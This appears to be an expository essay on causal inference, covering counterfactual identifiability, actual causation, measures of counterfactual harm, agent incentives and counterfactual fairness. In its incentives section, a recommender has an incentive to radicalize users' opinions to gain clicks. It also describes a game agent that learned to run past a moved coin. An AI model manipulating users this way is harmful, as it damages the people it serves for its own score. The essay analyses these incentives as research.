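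The probability of necessity and sufficiency fails the test in every graph where X affects Y. It requires both Y_{X=0} and Y_{X=1} for the same unit, so the mechanism for Y would have to run twice. Statisticians often take this limitation as a starting point and call it the fundamental problem of causal inference. Raghavan and Bareinboim derive it from the rule that each mechanism runs only once. The probability of sufficiency also fails the test for the same reason, because it combines Y_x with the actual Y.

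In the casino example, an experiment can establish that, among players who prefer A, 15% would win on A and 45% would win on B, but not how many would win on B *and* lose on A. That share could be anywhere from 30%, if everyone who would win on A would also win on B, to 45%, if nobody would win on both. Testing more players would not narrow this range.

Even so, the realizable distributions can be useful. Raghavan and Bareinboim simulate a person who wants to limit her time on a social media platform that exploits her habits:

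| How she chooses between phone and computer | Days within her limit |
|---|---|
| Follows her inclination | 65% |
| Chooses at random | 70% |
| Takes her inclination into account | 75% |
| Also logs in on a random device to see the adverts before choosing | 80% |

In *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, Park and Lee (2026) develop methods for discarding redundant choices in such problems. They require researchers to state which operations are physically possible, since a counterfactual that can be defined mathematically may not match any available experiment.

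### What counterfactual data can identify

Data from these experiments might also help us calculate distributions that we can't sample. *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) gives an algorithm that takes a causal graph and any collection of ordinary and counterfactual experiments. It finds a formula for the distribution we want whenever the graph and data determine that distribution.

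They also prove that if a distribution isn't realizable even with the most flexible experiments, no causal graph makes it identifiable from realizable data. At the lower layers of the causal hierarchy, by contrast, a graph often lets us calculate the effect of an intervention that nobody has carried out.

The theorem applies when we assume nothing about the functions beyond what the graph specifies. We can still get a single answer if we assume monotonicity or linearity, or if we have unusual data like Mr. A's.

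When a query isn't identifiable, counterfactual data may still narrow the range of possible answers. Suppose a player preferred A, played it and lost, and we want the probability that she would have won on B. Let q be the probability of winning on B among players who prefer A, and p the probability that they lose on A. The probability we want is at least (q + p − 1)/p, or 0 if that is negative, and at most q/p, or 1 if that is greater than 1. With q = 0.45 and p = 0.85, it is between 0.35 and 0.53.

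Now add a third machine, C. Suppose a third of the players prefer each machine, and they still win 15% of the time on their preferred machine and 30% on a random one. The winning rates on B for players who prefer A and players who prefer C must add up to 3 × 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.75, so q could be anything from 0 to 0.75. If we record players' intentions and find that q is again 0.45, the range becomes much narrower:

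| Data | Two machines | Three machines |
|---|---|---|
| Records and an ordinary trial | 0.35 to 0.53 | 0 to 0.88 |
| The same, with recorded intentions | 0.35 to 0.53 | 0.35 to 0.53 |

Raghavan and Bareinboim's formula for ordinary data gives a wider range for two machines, from 0 to 0.71. The formula leaves out how often players win on B when they choose it themselves, so part of the improvement that Raghavan and Bareinboim derive does not require a new experiment.

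The same is true of their simulated addiction programme, which either offers a participant counselling or doesn't. For all participants together, the estimated benefit of counselling was between −1.3 and 1.6, so it wasn't clear whether to offer it. The estimated benefit was between 5.7 and 11.6 for people who would not otherwise have received counselling, and between −2.5 and −0.1 for those who would. With only two options, records and an ordinary trial are enough to estimate the separate ranges. But using them to decide whom to counsel requires knowing which group each new participant belongs to.

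The traffic-camera simulation, with three car colours, is a better demonstration. Edited videos reduced the range for the direct-effect query to a single value. For a query that combined the actual ticket decision with the decision for another colour, the range narrowed but still contained more than one value.

### Graphs that make only testable assumptions

The usual graphical models don't match this division between testable and untestable counterfactuals. A causal Bayesian network doesn't include assumptions about people's natural choices under an intervention, while the graph of a structural causal model implies independences that no experiment can check. *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* (Yang and Bareinboim, 2025) defines two kinds of model between these two.

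The first belongs to what they call layer 2.25, which covers experiments that record the natural value of X and then send one random value to all of X's effects, as in the casino. Single-world intervention graphs represent the same kind of situation. The second belongs to layer 2.5, where each effect can receive its own value, as with the two names on the CV.

One of their graphs has a person's diet, X, affecting both body mass index, Z, and cholesterol, Y, with no hidden common causes. The levels of the hierarchy allow progressively stronger claims:

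| Model | An independence it can express | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal Bayesian network | Z and Y, when someone sets the diet | Assign diets at random |
| Layer 2.25 | X, Z_x and Y_x | Record each person's intended diet first |
| Layer 2.5 | X, Z_{x'} and Y_x | Make one diet act on body mass and another on cholesterol |
| Full counterfactual model | The pair (Z_x, Z_{x'}) and the pair (Y_x, Y_{x'}) | No experiment |

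Yang and Bareinboim prove that the counterfactual calculus, with added checks on the graph, is sound and complete for the two new models. Each step in a derivation is then a claim that experiments could in principle refute. In practice, the test for layer 2.5 may be as unavailable as the one for the full model, since nobody knows how to feed a person two diets at once and keep their effects separate.

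### How much of the objection survives

Dawid was wrong if he meant that no counterfactual distribution can be studied by experiment. But he could reply that the new experiments don't need counterfactuals. A player's stated intention is an ordinary variable, and the winning rate among players who intended to play A and were assigned to B is an ordinary frequency. Dawid (2014) covers the effect of treatment on the treated within a decision-theoretic approach that doesn't use potential responses. Similarly, the colour of a car and its colour in a video are two variables, and Raghavan and Bareinboim's analysis of the traffic camera begins with an ordinary intervention on the video.

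To interpret these results as counterfactuals, we have to assume that players would have done what they said, or that the system gets information about a car's colour only from the pixels that the auditors change. These assumptions concern the actual world and are at least partly testable. So the remaining disagreement about realizable distributions is largely about vocabulary.

The objection is much stronger for claims about two responses of the same outcome. To say that a drug killed a particular patient, for example, we need to know that the patient died with the drug and would have survived without it. Raghavan and Bareinboim's results support Dawid here, since they rule out both a direct experiment and a calculation from the graph. The exception is a system that we can restore to exactly the same state. A programmer can observe both responses by rerunning a program with the same random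 numbers and a different input.

However, Jeffreys's Law still allows some conclusions about such questions. Models that fit the same data may give different probabilities, but the data can still limit them to a range, and reporting that range satisfies the principle. All the models that fit the figures for Mr. A imply that the drug killed him, so Dawid's principle permits that conclusion if the figures are right. For the cured headache, we can say that the probability is between 37.5% and 62.5%. We can't choose one coupling for convenience and report a single number as if it came from the data.

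## Causing an outcome and causing harm

We can know every function in a structural causal model and still disagree about what caused an event. In the firing squad, rifleman A shot and the prisoner died, but the prisoner would also have died if A had not fired, because B shot too. Was A's shot a cause of the death? This question is about an actual cause, which is an event that brought about an outcome in a particular case. Whether smoking causes cancer is instead a question about a general tendency.

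### The but-for test

Lawyers often answer such questions with the but-for test, which counts an event as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The probability of necessity is the probability that an event passes this test. The test gives the wrong answer when a second cause would have produced the same outcome. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim is just as good, so the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw. Her throw therefore fails the test, even though it broke the bottle.

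A model in which the bottle shatters if either of them throws is no help, because it treats the two throws alike. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses a model that also records whose rock hits the intact bottle. Let ST and BT be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, and 0 if they don't. The other variables are:

- Suzy's rock hits: SH ← ST
- Billy's rock hits: BH ← 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0, and 0 otherwise
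- The bottle shatters: BS ← max(SH, BH)

When both throw, SH is 1, BH is 0 and BS is 1.

### The modified Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern's modified version is simpler. By this definition, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome for a particular unit if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and the outcome both actually happened.
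2. There is a set of other variables such that, if we hold them at their actual values and change X to some other value, the outcome does not happen.
3. X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions. (X may be a set of variables.)

Suzy's throw meets all three conditions. She threw and the bottle shattered. If we hold BH at its actual value of 0 and set ST to 0, neither rock hits and the bottle stays whole. ST is a single variable, so nothing can be removed from it. Billy's throw fails the second condition. If we set BT to 0, Suzy's rock still hits and the bottle still shatters, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values.

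The but-for test is the special case of the second condition in which we hold nothing fixed, so every event that passes the test is an actual cause. The 2001 and 2005 definitions also let us set other variables to values they did not have, for example by supposing that Billy never threw. That makes Suzy's throw a cause, but the definitions then need extra conditions to keep Billy's from becoming one too, and these were hard to get right. Halpern gives the example of a prisoner who dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C shoots. A loads the gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does. A's loading the gun is a cause of the death under the 2001 definition, although nobody fired that gun, but not under the modified definition.

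In the firing squad, neither shot is a cause by itself under the modified definition, because the prisoner still dies if we set A to 0 and hold B at 1. The two shots together are a cause, because he lives if we set both to 0 but not if we change only one. Halpern calls each shot *part* of a cause, and suggests that what we call causes in ordinary language are often parts of causes in this sense.

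### An antidote and a poison

The definition has a strange result in a case from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The man drinks the coffee and survives. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, he dies, so by this definition the antidote is an actual cause of his survival. That seems wrong, because without the antidote there would have been no poison.

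We can't fix this by adjusting the second condition. If we take Billy's throw as given, the two stories have the same structure:

| | Bottle | Coffee |
|---|---|---|
| An event happens | Suzy throws | The bodyguard adds the antidote |
| A backup works only without that event | Billy's rock hits | The coffee contains no poison |
| Either is enough for the outcome | The bottle shatters | The man survives |

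Any definition based only on the equations must treat Suzy's throw and the antidote alike. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already concluded that there must be more to causality than the equations, and added a theory of what is normal. In a later version by Halpern and Hitchcock, an imagined world can show that something is a cause only if that world is at least as normal as the actual one. To show that the antidote saved the man, we need a world where the assassin poisons coffee that contains no antidote. This assassin would not do that, so we can dismiss that world as abnormal.

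But the case for Suzy's throw relies on a similar world, in which Billy throws accurately, nothing gets in the way, and his rock still doesn't hit. To keep the verdict on Suzy, we have to say that a missed throw is not unusual, while an assassin departing from his plan is. This is reasonable, but it is a judgement the modeller adds, much like a judgement about which possible world is closest.

### Degree of responsibility

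Actual causation is all or nothing, whereas we often want to say that one person contributed more than another. In 2004 the computer scientist Hana Chockler and Halpern defined an event's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other facts we would have to change before the outcome depended on the event. If the event played no part in causing the outcome, its degree of responsibility is 0.

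Suppose a candidate wins a vote by 17 to 2. Seven of her supporters would have to switch before each remaining vote for her became decisive, at 10 to 9, so each supporter has a degree of responsibility of 1/8. If she had won by 10 to 9, each supporter's degree of responsibility would be 1. This fits the modified definition, under which no single vote caused the 17–2 victory but any eight votes for the winner together did. Under the earlier definitions, Halpern reports, even the two votes for the loser can become causes of the victory if we add a third candidate who gets no votes.

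In the firing squad, each rifleman has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, since the prisoner's death would depend on A's shot if B had not fired, and likewise for B's. The captain's is 1, because his signal was necessary for both shots. These numbers don't depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore defined a separate degree of blame, which averages a person's responsibility over the situations she considered possible before she acted. Neither measure requires that she intended the outcome.

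### Harm as a comparison

An action can cause an outcome for someone without harming her, because the outcome may be good for her. Philosophers most often define harm by the counterfactual comparative account. On this view, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off without it.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a quantity. They compare an action a with a default action ā, such as giving no treatment. If we leave out the patient's other characteristics, the harm done by a when the outcome is y is

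h(a, y) = Σ_{y\*} P(Y_ā = y\* | a, y) · max{0, U(y\*) − U(y)},

where U measures how good an outcome is for her. We consider each outcome y\* that she might have had under the default action, count it only if it is better than what happened, and weight it by its probability given the facts. The benefit is the same sum with the two utilities exchanged.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the others. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Richens and colleagues assume that three independent factors determine how a patient responds: whether she would survive untreated, whether she is resistant to treatment 1, and whether she is allergic to treatment 2. With no treatment as the default, the results are:

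| Share of patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80% | 80% |
| Survive only because of the treatment | 30% | 40% |
| Die only because of the treatment | 0% | 10% |
| Would have died anyway | 20% | 10% |

An agent that cares only about patients' survival has no reason to prefer either treatment. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1, because it never kills a patient who would have lived without it.

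Richens and colleagues prove that the expected benefit of an action minus its expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility between that action and the default. Here both differences are 30 percentage points. Someone who maximizes expected utility therefore accepts any amount of extra harm that comes with an equal amount of extra benefit. To change this, they subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ measures aversion to harm. When the outcome is survival or death, this gives the earlier rule, to treat only if P(benefit) is greater than (1 + λ) P(harm).

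Aversion to harm is different from aversion to risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects an average return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. An AI assistant can multiply her investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 whatever happens, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that dislikes variance never makes the clever trade. It multiplies the investment if its aversion to variance is low and cancels it if its aversion is high. An assistant that dislikes harm makes the trade once λ is above about 12, because the trade can't leave Alice worse off than her original investment would have. At any lower value, it multiplies her investment by 20. Even an assistant that weighs a dollar of harm as heavily as twelve dollars of benefit would take a gamble that could turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss.

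### Agents trained only on outcomes

Most machine-learning systems learn from a score that depends on the situation, the action and the outcome. Richens and colleagues call this score a factual objective, because we can calculate it without knowing what would have happened otherwise. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful when treatment 1 is available.

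They prove that no factual objective reliably avoids strictly harmful actions. The theorem applies if the person's preferences depend at least partly on the outcomes of the default action and two other actions. Then, for any factual objective, some change in how actions produce outcomes makes at least one of the agent's best policies strictly harmful, even if the agent can retrain after the change.

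The two treatments show why. Suppose a designer lowers the score for deaths that follow treatment 2, so the agent learns to choose treatment 1. Later the mechanisms swap, so that treatment 1 cures 80% of patients and kills 20%, while treatment 2 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest. Both still have a survival rate of 80%. The agent's new data therefore look exactly like its old data, and it keeps choosing treatment 1 even though that treatment now kills patients.

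The theorem shows that such a change exists, but not that it is likely. Richens and colleagues also prove that an objective with a harm penalty is never strictly harmful, but calculating the penalty requires the correct causal model. After the treatments swap mechanisms, someone would have to discover the swap from evidence other than survival records.

### Choosing a dose

Richens and colleagues test how much difference a harm penalty makes by applying it to aripiprazole, a drug for schizophrenia. They use a published model, fitted to several randomized trials, that predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at each dose. The default is a dose of zero, so a patient is harmed if she would have done better without the drug.

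The dose with the greatest average improvement is 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. By lowering the dose, a doctor could halve the expected harm and lose only 0.2% of the average improvement, or reduce the harm by 90% and lose 2%.

Penalizing variance would also lead to a lower dose here, since outcomes vary more at higher doses. But if untreated patients' outcomes varied widely and the drug made them more alike, penalizing variance would lead to too high a dose, with less improvement and more harm.

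No patients received the lower doses in this study. The figures come from a fitted model and, as with De Lara's patient Alice, depend on an untested coupling between a patient's responses at different doses. The shape of the trade-off is plausible, but a different coupling could change the 90% figure.

### Pre-emption, missing benefits and the default

The comparative account has the same weakness as the but-for test. The philosopher Ben Bradley imagines that Batman dies of a heart attack, and a moment later a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so he would have been no better off. The comparative account therefore implies that the heart attack did not harm him.

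Richens and colleagues reply that we can restrict the comparison to certain causal paths. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them, we ask how Bob would have fared if Alice had not stolen them and Eve, as in the actual case, had not either. He would have kept his clubs, so Alice directly harmed him.

We don't always want to restrict the comparison in this way. Suppose Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. Now suppose instead that Alice shoots Bob, which prevents Eve from torturing him to death. The two stories have the same equations, but most of us would say that Alice harmed Bob in the robbery and not in the shooting. Richens and colleagues conclude that there are two kinds of harm, direct and total, and that we have to decide which one we are asking about. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object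 that this gives the modeller too much freedom to get the verdict she wants.

Another objection is that the comparative account confuses harming someone with failing to benefit him. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs and decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but Batman has hardly harmed him. Richens and colleagues avoid this result by making "no gift" the default action. If Batman were a shop assistant and Robin had already paid for the clubs, the default would be to hand them over, and keeping them would harm Robin.

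Whether an action did harm then depends on which action is the default. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a severe allergic reaction to the medicine. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the doctor took the default action and so did no harm. Beckers and colleagues consider this conclusion clearly wrong. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison, not a standard of good conduct, and that in this case we should compare the medicine with no treatment. But if no treatment is always the default, a doctor never harms a patient by neglecting them. For cases of neglect, Richens and colleagues would make the standard treatment the default.

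They compare this to asking whether a drug is effective, which also makes no sense until we say what we are comparing the drug with. That is a fair reply if we only want to understand a statement about harm. It is less satisfactory for a regulator who wants to limit the harm an AI system causes, since a company could choose the default that makes its system look best, and the regulator would have to fix the default in advance to prevent this.

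### Harm built on actual causation

Beckers and colleagues replace the but-for comparison with the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, and the default action with a default utility, d. This is a level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm. An action harms a person if:

1. the actual outcome is worse for her than d, and
2. taking this action rather than some alternative caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

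It *strictly* harms her if, in addition, the alternative would not in fact have led to something even worse.

Batman's heart attack meets both conditions if the default is that he stays alive. He lives if we remove the heart attack while holding fixed that the cannonball didn't kill him. When Batman keeps the golf clubs, Robin does no worse than the default, so he isn't harmed. A waiter who gets no tip is in the same causal position as Robin, but Beckers and colleagues would say he is harmed in the United States, where he can expect a tip, but not in European countries where he can't.

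They also use the definition to analyse a dispute about a self-driving car. The car detects a stationary vehicle ahead and swerves into the safety fence, injuring Bob, its driver. If it had done nothing, it would have hit the vehicle and injured him more severely. If we hold fixed that the car did not hit the vehicle, Bob would have been unhurt had it not swerved, so the car harmed him. But it did not strictly harm him, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and he would have steered around the vehicle. If we add that option to the model and Bob is right that he would have avoided the vehicle, the car did strictly harm him. The definition shows that Bob and the manufacturer disagree about which options the car had, but it doesn't settle the argument.

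In *Quantifying Harm*, the same three researchers measure harm by how far the actual outcome falls below the default or the better alternative, whichever is lower. If several alternatives qualify, they use the one that gives the most harm. Suppose a waiter expects a $20 tip on a $100 bill, but the customer has only $5 in cash. If she leaves $5, she does not harm him, because she could not have left more. If she leaves $1, the harm is equivalent to $4.

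Richens and colleagues reply with counterexamples. In one, a soldier is drowning and his officer decides not to rescue him. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier during a rescue, and another shoots him because there isn't one. The soldier would have died either way. But if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, the soldier survives when the officer attempts a rescue, so the officer harmed him by the definition of Beckers and colleagues. As in the poisoned coffee example, we are imagining something abnormal, here a sharpshooter who watches the rescue and, contrary to his plan, does nothing. A ranking of worlds by normality might remove the problem, but the definition of harm doesn't include one.

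A single default utility can also cause trouble when several people are involved. Suppose Alice keeps her golf clubs instead of giving them to Bob, and Eve then robs Bob, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding a club. Eve's robbery counts as harm only if the default is higher than Bob's well-being after the robbery. But with that default, Alice also counts as having harmed Bob by not giving him the clubs.

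The default utility is no easier to choose than the default action. In an example from *Quantifying Harm*, a patient can take a medicine that keeps her stable, which has a utility of 0.5, or have an operation that will either cure her completely or, with a small probability p, kill her. If the default is full health, the expected harm is 0.5 for the medicine and p for the operation, so the operation is less harmful. If she has grown used to the medicine and the default is 0.5, the expected harms are 0 and 0.5p, so the medicine is less harmful. *Quantifying Harm* presents this as an advantage, because it captures the idea that we shouldn't risk a bad outcome when a good enough one is guaranteed. But two doctors with the same facts could choose different defaults, recommend different treatments, and both claim to be minimizing harm.

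### Two verdicts on the same treatments

The two accounts also differ on treatments 1 and 2. *Quantifying Harm* takes being cured as the default and compares each treatment with every alternative. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients and harms all those it kills, including the half who would have died of the disease, because it killed them before the disease could. 20% of patients also die under treatment 1. Treatment 2 would have cured 80% of these, so treatment 1 harms 16% of all patients.

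We can apply the same reasoning to giving no treatment. Half of the patients die, and at least one of the treatments would have saved 92% of them, so withholding treatment harms 46%:

| | Survive | Harmed, according to Richens and colleagues | Harmed, according to *Quantifying Harm* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 20% |

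Treatment 2 is more harmful than treatment 1 on both accounts. Beckers and colleagues regard the first row as the main problem with the rival account. If the default is withholding treatment, a hospital does no harm by treating nobody, and a doctor who only wanted to avoid harm would withhold treatment rather than give treatment 2.

Richens and colleagues object to the 16% because we normally call a medicine less effective, not harmful, if it fails to save a patient whom another medicine would have saved. This seems to match ordinary usage. The account that gives the 16% also implies that treatment 1 would not be harmful if treatment 2 had never been invented, although its effects on patients would be the same. But if a doctor has both medicines, the patients she could have saved are surely relevant, whether or not we call them harmed.

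A practical difference is that applying the definition of Beckers and colleagues may require searching through every alternative action and every set of variables we could hold fixed, and the number of combinations grows very quickly. They expect most models of harm to be small enough for this search. But Richens and colleagues point out that even their dose model has infinitely many possible actions.

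### How much harm data can reveal

The 10% and 16% in the table depend on the assumption that the three factors are independent. On the comparative account, treatment 2 harms nobody if everyone who is allergic to it would have died of the disease, and it harms 20% of patients if they would all have survived. In both cases, a randomized trial of treatment 2 against no treatment would show survival rates of 80% with treatment and 50% without.

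A trial of treatment 1 would show the same two rates, so the share of patients harmed could again be anywhere from 0 to 20%. To know that treatment 1 harms nobody, we need to know that it never kills patients. Laboratory work or autopsies might show this, but counting survivors does not. Records of patients who chose their own treatment can sometimes narrow the range, as they did for Mr. A, but usually we will know only an upper limit on the share of people harmed.

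An upper limit may be enough for a designer who wants to keep harm below a fixed level. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) take this approach in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, for a system that helps people classify images. For each image, the system uses a trained classifier to shortlist labels, and the person must choose from the list. A short list removes many wrong labels, but sometimes it also removes the right one. In the paper, the system causes harm if a person who would have been right without it is wrong when using it.

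They start from answers that people gave without help and ask what would have happened with the system's help. Richens and colleagues' definition would start from answers given with the system's help, so someone would have to deploy the system first, which might cause the harm they were trying to measure.

How precisely we can estimate the harm depends on what we assume about shorter lists:

- *The stronger assumption.* If a person would find the right label on a longer list, she would also find it on any shorter list that includes it. Harm then occurs exactly when she is right by herself and the system leaves out the right label. This is a form of monotonicity, and no experiment can confirm it.
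- *The weaker assumption.* People are right at least as often, on average, with the shorter list. An experiment can check this, but it only gives a range for the harm.

Suppose that out of 100 images, people working alone correctly classify 4 whose correct label is missing from the system's list, and misclassify 20 whose correct label is on it. Under the stronger assumption, the harm is 4%. Under the weaker one, it is between 4% and 24%, because people using the system could make mistakes on up to another 20 images that they would have classified correctly without it.

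The designer then chooses a limit, α, and uses a sample of n cases to decide how long the lists must be. With the stronger assumption, she needs

[n/(n + 1)] · Ĥ + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where Ĥ is the share of the sample in which the system would have caused harm. The added 1/(n + 1) allows for the possibility that the next case will be harmful. For a limit of 1%, she needs at least 99 cases, even if the system would have caused no harm in any of them.

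Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on noisy photographs with 16 possible labels. One dataset contained 32,431 answers from 145 people working without help, and a statistical model predicted how they would have done with the system. The other contained 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who used shortlists. The method usually kept the estimated harm below the limit. In both datasets, the system always caused some harm unless it listed every label, and there was a trade-off between accuracy and harm. In the first dataset, the most accurate version of each system exceeded the 1% limit.

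These results use the stronger assumption, so the limit is only as reliable as that assumption. With the weaker one, Straitouri and colleagues found that the gap between the lower and upper bounds was often large. The limit also applies to the average over all cases, so a medical system could stay within it and still harm one group of patients much more often than another.

### Harm as a guide to treatment

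A doctor who limits counterfactual harm may end up with more deaths overall, as the two treatments show, while the same policy in photograph labeling loses some accuracy. Dawid, Senn and others would ignore counterfactual harm and choose the treatment with the best expected outcome.

Suppose researchers improve treatment 2 so that it kills only 15% of patients and cures the other 85%. It now has a better survival rate than treatment 1, but if the allergy is still independent of the other factors, it harms 7.5% of patients. An agent with λ = 1 values treatment 2 at 0.85 − 0.075 = 0.775 and treatment 1 at 0.80, so it chooses treatment 1. As a result, five more patients in every 100 die than would with treatment 2.

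Another proposal is to adjust the calculation to match people's reactions. In *Quantifying Harm*, a manufacturer must choose a speed for its driverless cars. One trip in a million is fatal at the speed limit, and one in two million at 80% of the limit. The slower speed has lower expected harm, but most people prefer the faster one. The paper shows that treating such small probabilities as 0 reproduces this preference. It also notes that people can make the opposite mistake and give small probabilities too much weight. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, which led to more deaths. A weighting that reproduces these reactions may describe how people think about harm, but that doesn't justify using it to decide how a car should behave.

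The idea that harm has special weight is more convincing in a different kind of case. Billy is a healthy man walking past a hospital where five patients will die without organ transplants. Killing him for his organs would save four more lives than leaving him alone. If we measure harm against everyone's current health, taking his organs harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody, which seems right.

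Billy's case differs from a choice between medicines because we know in advance who will be worse off. Taking his organs reduces his chance of survival to 0. As far as anyone can tell beforehand, the improved treatment 2 gives every patient a better chance of survival than treatment 1, so our reasons for sparing Billy are not reasons to withhold it. If doctors could test for the allergy, they would no longer have to weigh harm against benefit. They could give treatment 1 to the 15% of patients who are allergic and treatment 2 to everyone else, and 97% would survive.

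## Intention, incentives and fairness

We can say that an action harmed someone without knowing why the agent chose it. But a court will want to know whether a doctor meant to kill her patient, and the designers of a recommendation system may want to know whether the system gains anything by changing its users' opinions. To answer such questions, we ask what the agent would have done if a particular outcome had been certain anyway, or what it would have gained if its action had affected only one thing.

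### A recommender and its user

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, study these questions with a structural causal influence model, which adds decision variables and utility variables to a structural causal model. A decision variable has no function until the agent chooses one, called a policy. A utility variable is a number whose average the agent tries to maximize. Once the agent has chosen a policy, the model is an ordinary structural causal model, and we can use potential responses as before. Dawid proposed a model of this kind in 2002, despite his doubts about counterfactuals. The model's graph alone is called a causal influence diagram.

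One of their examples is a post recommender that might get more clicks by making its users' opinions more predictable. In a small version with invented numbers, the recommender chooses the first post that a new user sees, either a sober news report or an angry rant. Its utility is the number of posts she clicks on in the following week.

- *Sex, A.* Half of the users are men and half are women.
- *Interest in politics, I.* A man is interested if U_I is below 0.5 and a woman if U_I is below 0.3, where U_I is uniform between 0 and 1.
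- *First post, D.* This is the decision. The recommender sees I before it chooses.
- *Opinion, O.* The user's opinion becomes extreme if she is interested and sees a rant. Otherwise it stays moderate.
- *Quarrels, Q.* Users with extreme opinions quarrel with their friends.
- *Clicks, C.* An interested user clicks on 5 posts and an uninterested one on 3. Extreme opinions add 4 clicks, and seeing a rant first subtracts 1.

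The diagram contains the chain A → I → D → O → Q, with further arrows from I to O and from each of I, D and O to C.

| User | First post | Opinion afterwards | Quarrels | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interested | Report | Moderate | No | 5 |
| Interested | Rant | Extreme | Yes | 8 |
| Not interested | Report | Moderate | No | 3 |
| Not interested | Rant | Moderate | No | 2 |

The best policy is to show rants to interested users and reports to everyone else, which earns an average of 5 clicks.

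### Response incentives and control incentives

A policy *responds* to a variable X if setting X to some value would change the decision for at least one unit, so that D_x(u) ≠ D(u). There is a response incentive on X if every optimal policy responds to it. In our example, there is a response incentive on both interest and sex, although a user's sex is not an input to the recommender. A man with U_I = 0.4 is interested in politics and gets a rant. If he had been a woman, he would not have been interested and would have got a report.

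To test for a response incentive using only the diagram, we first remove the arrows into the decision from any observation that can't help. An observation can't help if the decision and the other observations d-separate it from the utility that the decision affects. There can be a response incentive on X only if a directed path from X to the decision remains. Suppose we let the recommender see each user's sex. Interest and the first post d-separate sex from clicks, so we remove the arrow A → D. But the path A → I → D remains, so the diagram allows a response incentive on sex.

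Sometimes a designer wants a response incentive. For example, an AI system with a shutdown button should have an incentive to respond when someone presses it.

An instrumental control incentive concerns what the agent can gain by influencing a variable. We keep the agent's actual decision but give X the value it would have had under another decision, d. If this changes the expected utility under every optimal policy, there is a control incentive on X. For the user's opinion, the condition is

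E[C_{O_d} | I] ≠ E[C | I].

The left side contains a nested counterfactual like those we used to separate direct from indirect effects. An interested user who sees a rant clicks on 8 posts. If she saw the rant but kept the opinion she would have had after a report, she would click on only 4. The recommender therefore has a control incentive on her opinion. It has none on an uninterested user's opinion, which stays moderate whatever the recommender shows her.

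The graphical test is simpler here, because it only requires a directed path from the decision through X to a utility variable. Opinion is on such a path. Quarrels are not, because they have no effect on clicks. The recommender would get more clicks if more users were interested in politics, but interest is not on such a path either, because the recommender's posts cannot increase it.

Everitt and colleagues prove that both tests are sound and complete. If the path is missing, no model with that diagram has the incentive. If the path is present, at least one such model does, but ours might not. For instance, suppose extreme opinions added clicks only for users with no interest in politics. The path D → O → C would remain, but there would be no control incentive on opinion, because those users never become extreme. The diagram also doesn't show which of two incentives is stronger, and it is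 only useful if its arrows are right.

A more serious limitation is that both definitions are about optimal policies, and a trained system's policy may not be optimal. The system might never try a rant during training, or it might learn to pursue something that was only correlated with clicks. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses an example from CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved it, the agent ran past it to the end. An optimal player would have had a control incentive on the coin, but this agent had learned to run right. Conversely, a recommender with no incentive to change anyone's opinion may still do so by accident.

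### Treating a person the same

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different demographic group. Let A be a protected attribute such as race or sex, and X everything else we observe about the person. For every decision d and every alternative value a′, the definition requires

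P(D_{A=a} = d | X = x, A = a) = P(D_{A=a′} = d | X = x, A = a).

The recommender violates this condition. A man who is interested in politics is certain to get a rant. His U_I is below 0.5, so the probability that it is below 0.3 is 0.6, and this is the probability that he would have got a rant if he had been a woman.

Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when there is a response incentive on that attribute. A path from the attribute to the decision is enough to make unfairness possible, but not to make every optimal policy unfair. If the recommender could see a user's sex, it could treat two equally interested users differently, but it would gain nothing by doing so. It does gain by responding to interest, which depends on sex.

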